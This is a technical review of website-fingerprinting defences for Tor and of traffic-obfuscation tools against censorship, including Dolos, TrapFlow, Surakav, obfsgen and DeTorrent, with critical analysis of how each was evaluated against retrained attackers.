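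Shan and colleagues assume that the attacker has Dolos's source code but not the secret. He can run Dolos on his own page loads with a secret he chooses and train on the result. Under these conditions, Dolos made the classifier mislabel at least 94.4% of traces with 30% bandwidth overhead. The tests covered five attacks, including DF and Var-CNN, on the DF dataset and a larger one with 900 sites. A patch from the first day still gave over 93% protection six weeks later against an attacker who kept retraining on fresh traces.

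They then tried a series of countermeasures, mostly with Var-CNN on the 900 sites:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Trains on traces from many different secrets | Protection falls to 87% at its lowest |
| Trains repeatedly on patches computed against his own classifier | 94% to 96% protection |
| Randomly flips or drops packets before training and classifying | 95% to 97% protection |
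| Cuts off the end of each trace | Over 94% protection |
| Looks for sequences that recur in 100 visits by one user to one site | 5% success, or 92% if Dolos does not flip packets |
| Trains a classifier to tell patches from ordinary packets | 58% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
| Trains a classifier to avoid the features that Dolos uses | 8% accuracy on ordinary traffic |

They also report that combining evidence from repeated visits, as in the Mockingbird test, did not work. These tests are more thorough than those of most perturbation defences, but every attack uses only packet directions. Dolos does not change the timing of real packets, and Shan and colleagues leave attacks that use timing to future work. Timing helped attackers considerably in later retests of other perturbation defences.

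Dolos also has to send the patch and its schedule to the bridge, which inserts the incoming dummy packets. The bridge operator can therefore tell which packets are fake. Mathews and colleagues point out that defences built into bridges give no protection against a malicious bridge.

*AWA* (2020) introduces the secret at an earlier stage. It uses secret random elements when training a separate network for each website, called a transformer, to alter that site's traces. Two people who train their own transformers will therefore alter traces differently. The paper describes a universal and a non-universal version and presents both as more resistant to adversarial training. Much as with Dolos, an eavesdropper can run the same procedure but should not get the same result.

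### Triggers that exploit retraining

Liang, Gong and colleagues (2024) designed *TrapFlow* to turn an eavesdropper's retraining against him. It adapts backdoor attacks on neural networks, in which someone adds examples with a hidden pattern, or trigger, to the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. The defender chooses a target page and adds triggers to its traffic. The eavesdropper records these traces under their correct label, and his classifier learns to associate the trigger with that page. When the trigger later appears in traffic from other sites, the classifier attributes that traffic to the target page.

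The trigger consists of dummy incoming packets, by default in seven bursts. Tor's exit relay would insert them, because it can see which site the user is visiting. Liang and colleagues choose the trigger to maximise an edit distance, a measure of how many changes separate the defended trace from the original. A static version searches for the best insertion points, but it needs the complete trace and so cannot run on a live connection. The dynamic version picks the points at random and uses a small recurrent network to set the length of each burst from the traffic so far.

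With 20,000 dummy packets per trace, the dynamic version reduced the accuracy of RF, an attack that counts packets in fixed time slots, from 99.0% to 5.8%. With 4,000, accuracy fell to 16.8%. The published overheads of 73.7% and 14.7% are hard to reconcile with these packet counts. In Holland and colleagues' test on the same dataset, 2,000 dummy packets per load came to 90.2% of the real traffic, so 20,000 should come to about 900%. Liang and colleagues average the overhead over the entire dataset, which may include traces without triggers. Padding on this scale could also lower accuracy without any backdoor. Each burst would contain about 2,857 packets, so two bursts would fill most of the 5,000 positions that DF normally reads.

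Liang and colleagues tested four ways for an attacker to adapt. He could delete incoming packets at seven random places in each training trace, filter out traces that look unusual, or train for 50 passes instead of 30. He could also fine-tune, which here means training the finished classifier for another 20 passes on a small set of traces without triggers. The table gives the highest accuracy that RF, DF or Tik-Tok reached in each case:

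| Attacker's response | Static | Dynamic | Improved dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| Random removal | 19.5% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Filtering | 6.4% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Longer training | 6.8% | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning on clean traces | 8.8% | 28.5% | 9.7% |

Fine-tuning worked best against the dynamic version, and random removal against the static one. Liang and colleagues then designed the improved version to withstand fine-tuning. Its trigger resembles the target page's ordinary bursts, so a classifier that unlearns the trigger also gets worse at recognising the page.

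All of these tests make the unusual assumption that only the target page's traces contain triggers in the attacker's training data. But Liang and colleagues want triggers in the traffic of every protected site once the defence is deployed. An attacker who visited those sites to collect training data would then record triggers under every label, so a trigger would no longer point to one page. The exit relay could not prevent this, because it does not know who is visiting. Liang and colleagues argue that retraining only strengthens the link between trigger and target, but this would hold only if the other sites' training traces had no triggers. None of the four tests used a classifier trained on correctly labelled traces with triggers from all the sites, which an ordinary adaptive attacker would have, so the low accuracies are weak evidence that TrapFlow survives retraining.

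### What a secret protects

In Shan and colleagues' tests of patches based on a secret, an attacker who trained on many other secrets picked the correct site out of 900 about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. This result does not quite support their claim that attackers cannot overcome such patches "unless they compromise the user's secret".

Sites A and B from the earlier example, which load in about 100 and 120 packets, show how this can happen. Suppose each user's secret adds a fixed number of dummy packets, between 0 and 60, to each site. The attacker tries the software with his own secret, which adds 50 packets to A and 5 to B. He sees 150 packets for A and 125 for B, and concludes that the longer load is A. The victim's secret adds 5 to A and 50 to B, giving 105 and 170, so the attacker gets every visit wrong and the defence appears to give perfect protection.

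If the attacker trains on many sampled secrets instead of a single wrong one, he learns that site A ranges from 100 to 160 packets and site B from 120 to 180. Anything below 120 must be A and anything above 160 must be B. He has to guess only in between, and if all amounts of padding are equally likely, he is right about two thirds of the time overall. An attacker who trains on a single wrong secret is therefore effectively a fixed attacker. The protection that remains against many sampled secrets comes from the overlap between the sites' packet counts, which more padding or better-chosen padding could increase.

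For a single page load, the attacker does equally well whether the random choice comes from a key that the user has held for months or from a fresh draw. The attacker knows the same distribution in both cases, so the same classifier is best. A secret can therefore add no more protection than fresh randomness of the same kind. Over many visits it can be worse, because the same choice recurs. In the example, the victim's visits would form two clear groups, at 105 and 170 packets. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can similarly separate the Dolos-defended traces of different sites, but without knowing which site each group belongs to. The secret hides which site a group belongs to only while the attacker has no labelled visits from that user. Changing the secret regularly limits the damage, and the random flips blur the groups somewhat.

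Training on many wrong secrets teaches a classifier something about the sites, so comparing the secret to an encryption key is misleading. Trying many wrong keys for a good cipher reveals nothing about the message. Shan and colleagues calculate that the attacker's secret has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of selecting a target close enough to the user's to weaken the defence. That figure applies only to an attacker who has tried one secret, because a classifier trained on many does not need to find the right one.

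AdvTraffic's generator, like the one for blind perturbations, could not stay secret if Tor distributed it to everyone. Dolos avoids this problem because the software can be public while each user computes patches from a private seed, which takes 19 seconds per patch on a graphics processor or 43 on an ordinary one. But the eavesdropper can run the same software with as many seeds as his resources allow. The relevant measure is therefore his accuracy after training on enough secrets that adding more no longer improves it, with packet timing included. Shan and colleagues tested this using packet directions alone, without timing, and Mathews and colleagues did not include Dolos, AWA or AdvTraffic among the nine defences they retested.

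## Generators that imitate real traffic

A perturbation defence modifies a page's own traffic, which can leave much of the original for a retrained classifier to detect. Software can instead fit the page's data into a traffic pattern unrelated to the page. It adds dummy packets when the pattern has more packets than the page has ready, and delays the remaining data when the pattern has fewer. If the software followed a randomly chosen pattern exactly, an eavesdropper would learn little except how long the page took to load, however they trained their classifier.

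Tamaraw, a defence from 2014, has the client and the relay each send packets at a constant rate and stop only when the number of packets reaches a multiple of a fixed number. But pages load unevenly, so a constant rate delays data at busy moments and wastes dummy packets at quiet ones. Surakav, which Gong and colleagues published in 2022, instead sends traffic in patterns taken from synthetic page loads, which a GAN generates. These patterns should fit real data better, and so add less delay and fewer dummy packets. The generator takes up 3.4 megabytes and can produce patterns indefinitely, which spares Tor from having to distribute recorded page loads and keep them current.

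### Training the generator

Like Mockingbird, Surakav represents a page load as a sequence of burst lengths:

x = (b₁, b₂, …, b_ℓ)

Odd-numbered bursts leave the user and even-numbered ones arrive. The sequence contains no times, because Surakav draws those separately.

The generator G takes 500 random numbers, z, and a label for one of 100 websites. It outputs a burst sequence in the style of that site. It trains against a discriminator D, which sees the same label and gives each sequence a score. Leaving out the labels, the objective is that of WGAN-div, a variant of the Wasserstein GAN:

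min over G, max over D of E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))] − k · E[‖∇D(x̂)‖ᵖ]

- E[D(x)] is the average score of real sequences, which the discriminator tries to raise.
- E[D(G(z))] is the average score of generated sequences. The discriminator tries to lower it and the generator tries to raise it.
- The last term penalises the discriminator if its scores change too steeply between similar sequences. x̂ is the midpoint between a real and a generated sequence, ∇D(x̂) measures how fast the score changes there, and the constants are k = 2 and p = 6. Without this penalty, the discriminator could widen the gap between the first two terms indefinitely by multiplying all its scores.

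The difference between the first two terms estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the generated distribution into the real one. The estimate falls towards zero as the generated sequences improve, so it indicates when to stop training, which an ordinary GAN's loss does poorly.

A sequence can look real without resembling the site on its label. Gong and colleagues therefore added a third network, the observer, which is a version of DF trained beforehand on real burst sequences. It classifies the generated sequences that the discriminator has accepted as real, and the generator then minimises

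L*_G = L_G + α · L_O

L_G is the estimated distance, L_O is large when the observer assigns sequences to the wrong sites, and α is 0.02. When the generator was trained with the observer, a DF classifier trained on real traces assigned 90% of generated sequences to the intended site, compared with 13% without the observer. This result measures how realistic the sequences are, not how much protection they provide. Unlike DeTorrent, Surakav does not train its generator against a network that attacks the defended traffic.

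### Fitting a page load to the pattern

For each page load, the client draws a random label and new random numbers and generates a reference trace. The label has no connection to the page that the user is visiting. A program called the regulator then exchanges data with the bridge in rounds:

1. The client waits for a random time. The waiting times follow a distribution learned from over 25 million real gaps between outgoing bursts, with a mean of about 42 milliseconds and a cap that is normally 100 milliseconds.
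2. It takes the next two bursts from the reference trace, one for each direction.
3. It sends an outgoing burst, along with a message that tells the bridge how much to send back.
4. The bridge replies immediately.

The size of each burst depends on the size of the reference burst, f, and the number of real cells waiting, r. A tolerance δ between 0 and 1 sets a lower bound L = (1 − δ)f and an upper bound U = (1 + δ)f:

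- If r is below L, the regulator sends L cells and makes up the difference with dummies.
- If r is between L and U, it sends exactly r cells.
- If r is above U, it sends U cells and keeps the rest for the next round.

For a reference burst of 100 cells and a tolerance of 0.4, the bounds are 60 and 140. If 30 real cells are waiting, the regulator adds 30 dummies. If 90 are waiting, it sends them as they are. If 200 are waiting, it sends 140 and holds back 60.

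The bridge also skips a reply with probability q when it has no real data to send, to avoid filling large reference bursts entirely with dummies. The software draws a new value of q between 0 and 1 for every page load.

An eavesdropper who has the generator still cannot predict the next pattern, because the pattern depends on random numbers the client has not yet drawn. The generator in Surakav therefore does not need to be secret, but like any public defence, Surakav has to withstand an attacker who trains on its output.

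### Tests on the live Tor network

Gong and colleagues ran Surakav on a private bridge and loaded pages over the real Tor network. For each defence, they collected 100 loads of each of 100 monitored sites and one load of each of 60,000 other sites. The attackers trained on nine tenths of the defended traces and classified the remaining tenth, in rotation, so every result is for an attacker retrained on defended traffic. Surakav's light setting has a tolerance of 0.6 and its heavy setting 0.4. The true positive rate (TPR) here counts only monitored visits that the attacker assigned to the correct site, and FPR is the false positive rate.

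| Defence | Data overhead | Time overhead | DF: TPR / FPR | Tik-Tok: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.2% / 0.5% | 96.7% / 0.7% |
| FRONT | 97% | 0% | 43.0% / 4.7% | 42.6% / 3.0% |
| Tamaraw | 121% | 26% | 15.2% / 1.2% | 13.0% / 0.5% |
| Surakav, light | 55% | 16% | 39.4% / 5.8% | 39.7% / 4.4% |
| Surakav, heavy | 81% | 17% | 8.1% / 2.7% | 6.3% / 1.0% |

The light setting reduces the true positive rate from 96% to 39%, so the published 57% reduction is in percentage points. This is slightly better protection than FRONT provides, while sending a little over half as much dummy traffic, although, unlike FRONT, it delays real packets. In the heavy setting, DF identified about 814 of the 10,000 monitored visits and wrongly flagged about 1,620 of the 60,000 others, so most of the visits it flagged were false positives.

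The heavy setting looks weaker in the closed world. With the same parameters, Tik-Tok identified 31% of page loads among 100 sites, where guessing would give 1%. The difference probably arises because an open-world classifier can also label a trace "unmonitored". Six in seven of its training traces were unmonitored, so that was usually the best label for an ambiguous trace. The low open-world true positive rate therefore does not mean that the traffic contained almost no information about the site.

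A third test supports this. In the main experiment, k-fingerprinting, an older attack based on many decision trees, detected only 0.01% of monitored visits under the heavy setting. When it watched for only one page at a time, it detected 83% of visits to that page, with a false positive rate of 19%. That many false alarms would make it nearly useless for a page that people rarely visit, but the attack clearly did better than chance. All the attacks in these experiments predate Surakav, and researchers have since tried newer ones on it.

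Like Dolos, this version of Surakav cannot protect users from the bridge itself. To do that, it would have to run at the middle relay. Gong and colleagues simulated that setup in combination with TrafficSliver, a defence that splits a page load over several circuits. An attacker at an entry relay carrying one of two circuits identified 23% of monitored visits with splitting alone, about 5% with Surakav's light setting added, and under 1% with its heavy setting.

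Tor would need substantial changes to support this. According to Gong and colleagues, its developers are reluctant to delay real packets because the waiting data could exhaust a relay's memory. *State Machine Frameworks for Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Witwer, 2023) reports that Tor's existing padding framework cannot delay packets at all. Maybenot, a newer framework, can delay them, but Witwer implemented only a precursor to Surakav in it.

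### What lower overhead gives away

Surakav's timing reveals little because the client draws the gaps at random, and Gong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining leakage to burst sizes. If the reference burst is 100 cells, and one page has 70 cells ready while another has 130, a regulator with a tolerance of 0.4 sends both bursts unchanged. With a tolerance of 0.2, it sends 80 and 120. It sends 100 for both only when the tolerance is zero, which adds 30 dummy cells for the first page and delays 30 real cells for the second. The eavesdropper learns little from one burst because he does not know the reference size. But a page load can contain hundreds of bursts, and a page with a lot of data will tend to push their sizes towards the upper bound.

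Some information would leak even at zero tolerance. The exchange lasts only until the page has loaded, so larger pages generally take more rounds. A missing reply also reveals that the bridge had no real data to send, since that is the only time it skips one.

Dummy cells and delays are what make different pages look alike, so a setting that saves on them has to follow the page's real volume more closely. Gong and colleagues measured this in the closed world by changing the tolerance:

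| Tolerance δ | Data overhead | Accuracy of DF and Tik-Tok after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 29% to 31% |
| 0.6 | about 44% | about 56% |
| 0.8 | about 21% | about 76% |
| 1.0 | 8% | 2 points lower than without a defence |

Skipping more replies has a similar effect. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.9 at a tolerance of 0.4 cut data overhead from 98% to 42% and raised Tik-Tok's accuracy from 23% to 53%. The cap on waiting times mattered much less. Lowering it from 120 to 60 milliseconds added 27 points of data overhead and reduced Tik-Tok's accuracy by under three points.

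They also estimated how many bits of information about the site each of about 3,000 traffic features carries by itself. The most informative feature carried 2.85 bits without a defence, 1.65 bits under the light setting and 1.59 bits under the heavy one. The last two figures are nearly the same, although DF detected almost five times as many visits under the light setting as under the heavy one. A classifier combines many features, so the leakage from the most informative one is a poor guide to the classifier's success.

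Choosing a reference trace that resembles the real page's trace would reduce overhead without changing the tolerance. Gong and colleagues suggest this for future work, but warn that the choice must depend only weakly on the real page, because otherwise it would help an attacker identify that page.

### Templates for a chosen site

WFD-EST, the defence in *A Dynamic Website Fingerprinting Defense by Emulating Spatio-Temporal Traffic Features* (2025), replaces the GAN's generator with a diffusion model. In training, a diffusion model adds random noise to real examples in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise. To create a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. WFD-EST uses about 1,000 steps to produce templates of packet sizes and gaps that imitate a target site. A discriminator adapted from MOMENT, a large pre-trained model of time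 series, also provides feedback during training.

WFD-EST then pads, inserts and delays packets to fit a template, using a tolerance rule of the same form as Surakav's. If no real packets are waiting in an interval, it adds nothing. This saves bandwidth but presumably leaves some of the page's own pauses visible.

The main experiment used 15,000 visits to three Chinese websites (the search engine Baidu, the shop Dangdang and the music service QQ Music) through an encrypted proxy called Shadowsocks. The researchers disguised each site as each of the others and tested how well two neural networks could distinguish the disguised traffic from genuine traffic of the target site. They measured this with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a defence, F1 was between about 0.95 and 0.99. WFD-EST reduced it to an average of 0.708, with 20.5% bandwidth overhead and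 11.3% time overhead. Mockingbird reduced it to 0.852, with about twice the overhead.

An attacker can still learn a good deal at a score of 0.708, since random guessing between two equally common classes would score about 0.5. The paper does not make clear whether the networks had trained on disguised traffic. If they had not, the results apply only to an attacker who does not adapt to the defence. In a further test with 92 sites, WFD-EST again reduced attack accuracy more than Mockingbird did, with lower overhead, but this test was also closed-world.

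The main experiment tests whether Dangdang traffic disguised as Baidu traffic can pass for real Baidu traffic. This is a problem because an eavesdropper who wants to know which site someone visited needs to distinguish disguised Dangdang traffic from disguised QQ Music traffic, and may not care whether either looks genuine.

### Hiding a site and hiding a tunnel

Research on website fingerprinting usually assumes that the eavesdropper already knows the person is using Tor. Censors instead want to find out whether a connection is a tunnel, such as a virtual private network or an encrypted proxy, so that they can block it.

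Let P_y be the distribution of protected traffic when the user visits site y, and let Q be the distribution of ordinary traffic on the same network. To hide the site, P_y has to be the same for every y. To hide the tunnel, the mixture of the P_y has to match Q. A constant stream of packets can hide the site very well, but a censor could easily spot it because hardly any ordinary connection looks like that. A different tunnel might always make site A look like an ordinary video stream and site B like an ordinary online shop. The censor would see nothing unusual, but an eavesdropper who knew the software could identify every visit.

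Researchers test site hiding by having a classifier identify which of many sites produced a sample of defended traffic. For tunnel hiding, the classifier has to distinguish tunnel traffic from ordinary traffic. Each false alarm would block a legitimate connection, so researchers often report how many tunnels a censor detects at a very low false positive rate.

*One-Prompt Censorship Evasion via Generative Diffusion Models* (Ling, Gan and Qian, 2026) presents FlowPaint, a system for evading censorship. FlowPaint turns packet headers into an image in which each row is a packet and each column is one of 1,088 header bits. The user types an instruction, such as to evade machine-learning classifiers, and a diffusion model built for editing photographs alters the image. A decoder converts the result back into packets and repairs fields that must be consistent, such as checksums and sequence numbers.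 About a quarter of the edited bits fall outside the repaired fields and can affect how the traffic looks to a censor. FlowPaint does not change the encrypted contents or add dummy packets.

Ling and colleagues trained four classifiers on FlowPaint traffic and three of four common encrypted protocols, then tested them with the fourth protocol added, holding out each protocol in turn. With false positives limited to 0.1%, a single decision tree detected no FlowPaint traffic, DF detected 80% to 92%, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected 94% to 99%. A censor would use the best classifier available, so FlowPaint would rarely escape detection under these conditions. FlowPaint still did better than obfs4, the obfuscation protocol that Tor bridges commonly use, which DF and the random forest detected at least 94% of the time.

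Ling and colleagues object that the random forest's result is an upper bound, because they set its threshold using the ordinary traffic in the test. At its default threshold, it flagged about 25% of ordinary traffic, which they consider too much for any censor to accept. But one protocol, held out of training, made up exactly a quarter of the ordinary test traffic. The classifier was probably flagging that protocol because it was missing from the training data, and a real censor could add it.

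FlowPaint also got past three simulated censors that apply fixed rules, but Ling and colleagues did not test it on a live national firewall or check whether it hides which website a person visits.

### A schedule that ignores the application

Most tools that disguise tunnels act only when an application sends something, and then pad, split or delay it. *obfsgen* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can only make bursts larger and delays longer, which are traits that already make tunnels stand out. Their system sets its own schedule for the size and time of every record, the unit of encrypted data in TLS, which is the protocol that protects most web traffic. At each scheduled time, it fills the record with whatever data is waiting and pads the rest. Unlike Surakav, it does not adjust the size to the amount waiting.

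The schedule comes from a sequence model trained on connections that Wu and colleagues recorded at their campus gateway over 33 days. After filtering, they had 26 million connections and used 90% of them for training. The model gives a sequence of M records the probability

p(x₂, …, x_M | x₁) = ∏ p(sᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) · p(tᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

where the product runs from i = 2 to M. Record xᵢ consists of sᵢ, its size and direction, and tᵢ, the delay before it. The model predicts sᵢ from all earlier records and then tᵢ from those records and sᵢ. Simpler models that look back only one or two records miss longer connections, such as a response to a request sent much earlier.

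The two ends of the tunnel have to coordinate, and obfsgen offers two ways to do this. In synchronous mode, both ends compute the same complete plan from a shared random seed and take turns following it. In asynchronous mode, each end predicts its next record from what it has sent and received so far. Sometimes each end is waiting for the other to send, so the wait has a deadline.

Wu and colleagues tested three kinds of censor. A blocklisting censor trains classifiers on existing tunnels and ordinary traffic. An allowlisting censor trains them on ordinary traffic alone and flags anything that deviates from it. A white-box censor has obfsgen's code and trained weights, so it can generate as much obfsgen traffic as it wants for training. The table gives the highest AUC any classifier achieved, where AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random tunnel connection as more suspicious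 than a random ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Censor | Existing tunnels | obfsgen, asynchronous | obfsgen, synchronous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklisting | 1.000 | 0.581 | 0.561 |
| Allowlisting | 0.965 | 0.642 | 0.605 |
| White-box | not tested | 0.764 | 0.838 |

The white-box censor corresponds to an adaptive attacker in website fingerprinting, and does considerably better than the other censors. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, which China's national firewall is estimated to have accepted when blocking other tunnels, the white-box censor's best classifier by AUC detected 7.8% of asynchronous and 5.2% of synchronous connections. These rates are low for single connections, but a computer opens many, and 7.8% is 13 times the rate at which the classifier flagged ordinary traffic. A censor who looked at all of a user's connections together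 could therefore do better.

The way obfsgen coordinates its two ends makes it partly detectable. When Wu and colleagues replayed real connections through the same coordination mechanism without the model, the white-box censor still reached an AUC of 0.654 in asynchronous mode and 0.709 in synchronous mode. In synchronous mode, neither end sends while a record from the other is in transit, although such overlap occurred in 39% of the training connections. The deadline in asynchronous mode is another artificial rule that a censor could learn to recognise. Wu and colleagues see no good way to avoid such rules.

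One suggestion is that each group of users could keep its model's weights secret, as existing tools do with access keys. Each group would then have to train its own model, and outsiders could not check how well that model worked. Surakav can publish its generator because it does not try to hide that its traffic is artificial.

Scheduling traffic independently of the application adds overhead and limits throughput. With a round-trip time of 100 milliseconds, obfsgen sent between two and three bytes for every byte of application data, and one connection carried only about a third of what the server's application produced. To carry more, obfsgen can open several connections in parallel when the application has data to send. The user's activity therefore still affects when connections appear and how many are open, even though it doesn't affect the schedule within each one. Wu and colleagues leave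 disguising these patterns to future work.

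## Generators trained against a learning opponent

Surakav's generator learns to imitate web traffic, but it isn't trained against an eavesdropper who studies its output. Holland and colleagues trained DeTorrent against such an opponent. One network schedules dummy packets while another tries to identify the padded traffic, and the two learn in alternation. Because the opponent keeps adjusting to the padding, this training is meant to teach the generator a strategy that still works after a real attacker retrains. DeTorrent only adds packets, without delaying real ones.

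### How DeTorrent schedules padding

Training requires a gradient from the opponent's output back to the padding, which is hard to get if a trace is a list of individual packets. Holland and colleagues instead divide the first 50 seconds of a page load into 256 time slots, called bins, and record only the number of incoming packets in each. Padding then becomes addition, so a bin with 30 real packets and 12 dummies holds 42. The bins are spaced logarithmically, so they are short at the start of the load, when most of the traffic arrives, and longer towards the end.

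The generator is an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that Liu and colleagues used as an attacker. At each step it receives the number of real packets in the previous bin, the time since the start and random noise, and outputs how much of a fixed padding budget to use in the next bin. It can't use the count for the current bin, because that count isn't complete until the bin ends.

Everything else follows hand-written rules that the generator does not learn. Within a bin, the dummy packets start at a random moment and follow one another at random intervals. The software adds outgoing dummies whenever the ratio of outgoing to incoming packets falls below one to five.

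### The embedder and the discriminator

When the opponent was an ordinary website classifier, the generator learned only to push traces just across the classifier's current decision boundary, and retraining the classifier undid the effect. Holland and colleagues give no accuracy figures for this version.

They replaced the classifier with two networks. The embedder, E, turns a trace into 256 numbers, which serve as coordinates in an abstract space. It trains on three traces at a time: an anchor A, another trace P from the same site, and a trace N from a different site. It minimises the triplet loss

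L = max( ‖E(A) − E(P)‖² − ‖E(A) − E(N)‖² + m, 0 )

where the margin m is 1. If the squared distance from A is 0.5 to P and 1.2 to N, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once N is at a squared distance of 1.5 or more. Traces from the same site therefore end up closer together than traces from different sites.

The embedder then stays fixed while the generator G and the discriminator D train against each other on

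ℓ = ‖ D(x + G(z, x)) − E(x) ‖

- x is the original trace as a list of bin counts, and z is the random noise.
- G(z, x) is the padding, which the program adds to x bin by bin.
- E(x) is the position of the original trace in the embedder's space.
- D sees only the padded trace and guesses that position.

The discriminator minimises ℓ and the generator maximises it. In each round, the program pads a batch of traces and updates the discriminator. It then pads the same traces again with new noise and updates the generator. Holland and colleagues also tried training one network for several batches in a row, but alternating after every batch gave the best defence.

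When the discriminator is a classifier, a small shift across a decision boundary can turn a right answer into a wrong one. When it is scored by the distance between its prediction and the correct answer, a slightly wrong prediction adds little to its loss, so the generator gains more by removing information about the original trace. This reduces the incentive to rely on small shifts but doesn't rule them out, because a small change in a network's input can also change its prediction a lot.

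### Results against retrained attackers

Holland and colleagues compared DeTorrent with other defences that only add packets, and trained the attacks on traffic from each defence. Two of the rivals, Spring and Interspace, are padding programs that came out of a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered candidate programs and kept those that best resisted DF. Interspace also varies its strategy at random from one page load to the next. The results on BigEnough were:

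| Defence | Bandwidth overhead | Tik-Tok accuracy | DF accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| WTF-PAD | 86.8% | 62.4% | 59.7% |
| Spring | 102.7% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| Interspace | 96.7% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| FRONT | 95.0% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| DeTorrent | 98.9% | 31.9% | 30.0% |

DeTorrent reduces Tik-Tok's accuracy by 10.5 points more than FRONT does, at nearly the same overhead. Holland and colleagues trained the generator on some parts of the dataset and used it to pad another part, in rotation, so it had not seen the traces it defended. DeTorrent gave weaker protection on the DF dataset. On BigEnough, Tik-Tok reached 48.2% accuracy after training on ten padded copies of each trace.

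More padding lowered the attack's accuracy, but with diminishing returns. When Holland and colleagues raised DeTorrent's budget from 1,000 to 7,000 incoming dummy packets, overhead rose from about 40% to about 210% and Tik-Tok's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.8%. The increase from 5,000 to 7,000 packets accounted for only 4.9 points of that drop. They attribute this to large and unusual pages, which are hard to disguise because DeTorrent can add packets but not remove or delay them. DeTorrent still outperformed FRONT at a lower budget. Tik-Tok reached 43.8% accuracy against DeTorrent at 54.3% overhead, and 54.3% against FRONT at 59.5% overhead.

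A defence has to protect visits to sites that were not in its training data. To test this, Holland and colleagues trained a generator on 50 of the BigEnough sites and used it to defend the other 45. The Tik-Tok attack identified 40.3% of those page loads, compared with 39.6% when the generator had trained on the same 45 sites. The padding therefore transfers well to new sites, at least within one dataset. Both figures are higher than the 31.9% measured with more sites, probably because the attacker had fewer to choose from.

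DeTorrent was tested live in September 2022, running between a browser and two private Tor bridges during 100 visits to each of 250 popular sites. The generator had been trained on BigEnough and was not updated for the test. The Tik-Tok attack reached 21.5% accuracy, and DeTorrent's overhead was 88.8%. The result doesn't show whether DeTorrent works better on live traffic than in simulation, because 250 sites are harder to tell apart than 95 and the paper gives no accuracy for undefended traffic from the same crawl. The test does show that the system is practical to run. The generator is only 358 kilobytes, and a small rented server handled five connections at once at less than half its capacity.

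### The flow-correlation version

In a flow correlation attack, an observer at both ends of the Tor network matches the traffic entering it with the traffic leaving it to learn who is visiting what. With N flows at each end there are N² possible pairs, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false matches than true ones.

For this version, Holland and colleagues dropped the embedder. The discriminator estimates the probability that an entering flow and a leaving flow belong together, while the generator pads the entering flow to increase the discriminator's error. The researchers argue that the problem with decision boundaries does not arise when there are only two possible answers.

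The DeTorrent paper tests its defence against DeepCoFFEA, a flow-correlation attack that compares embeddings of short stretches of traffic from the two ends of a connection. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the attack found about 13% of true pairs under DeTorrent, about 30% under Decaf, which pads with patterns from previously recorded traffic, and 34% under FRONT. A generator trained to defend against website fingerprinting did almost as well against DeepCoFFEA as the one trained against flow correlation. The flow-correlation generator was less effective against website fingerprinting, reducing the accuracy of the Tik-Tok attack only to 45.8%.

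### What the training would have to guarantee

Holland and colleagues do not expect attackers to gain much simply from knowing that DeTorrent is in use, because the discriminator has already adapted to the generator during training. To see what this argument requires, let A(f, G) be the share of traces that classifier f identifies when generator G pads them. The attacker chooses f after seeing G, so the ideal generator is the one that solves

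min over G of max over f of A(f, G)

If training solved this minimax problem, no attacker could exceed the resulting accuracy, however much they retrained. But the maximum is over all possible classifiers, including ones not yet invented. DeTorrent's training replaces them with one network that receives only bin counts, updates that network once per round instead of finding its best response, and replaces accuracy with a distance.

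Sites A and B from the earlier examples, which load in 100 and 120 packets, show how such substitutions can fail. Suppose the generator can add either 0 or 40 packets to A and never pads B, and the opponent can use only a single cut-off. The opponent first labels anything above 110 packets as B. The generator responds by always padding A to 140, so the opponent gets every visit to A wrong. The opponent then moves its cut-off to 130 and labels anything above it as A, which is always correct. The generator stops padding, and the opponent is wrong about A again. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. If training ends just after the generator's turn, the opponent's accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, but an attacker who retrains will reach 100%.

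Now suppose training does find the minimax solution, which is to pad A at random half the time. A then has either 100 or 140 packets, B has 120, and an attacker with a single cut-off is right at most 75% of the time. But an attacker with two cut-offs can label everything between 110 and 130 as B and be right every time. The generator therefore offers no protection against a slightly more flexible attacker, even though it is the best possible one against its training opponent.

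Research on GANs has found versions of both problems. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora et al., 2017) showed that training can appear successful while the generated data remain far from the target by standard measures. Closeness does carry over from the training sample to new data on a weaker measure, which depends on what networks like the discriminator can detect. The paper also proved that an approximate equilibrium exists for a special class of generators, but whether one always exists remained open. The guarantees in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) hold only when the set of possible discriminators is small enough, so a more flexible opponent may need more traces to learn anything that applies beyond them.

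An opponent can also fail in training even though the information it was trained to recover is still present. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained text classifiers against a network that tried to recover facts about the writers from the classifiers' internal representations. By the end, this network did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards on the same representations did substantially better. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result in which the later classifier was a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, so the later attacker doesn't have to be especially powerful.

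Holland and colleagues tested DeTorrent by training DF and Tik-Tok on the finished generator's output rather than relying on the discriminator's own score, so the 31.9% already includes retraining. But they based the discriminator on DF's architecture, and Tik-Tok is DF with timing added. Because the attacks in the test closely resembled the discriminator, the results are less informative about attackers with a different design.

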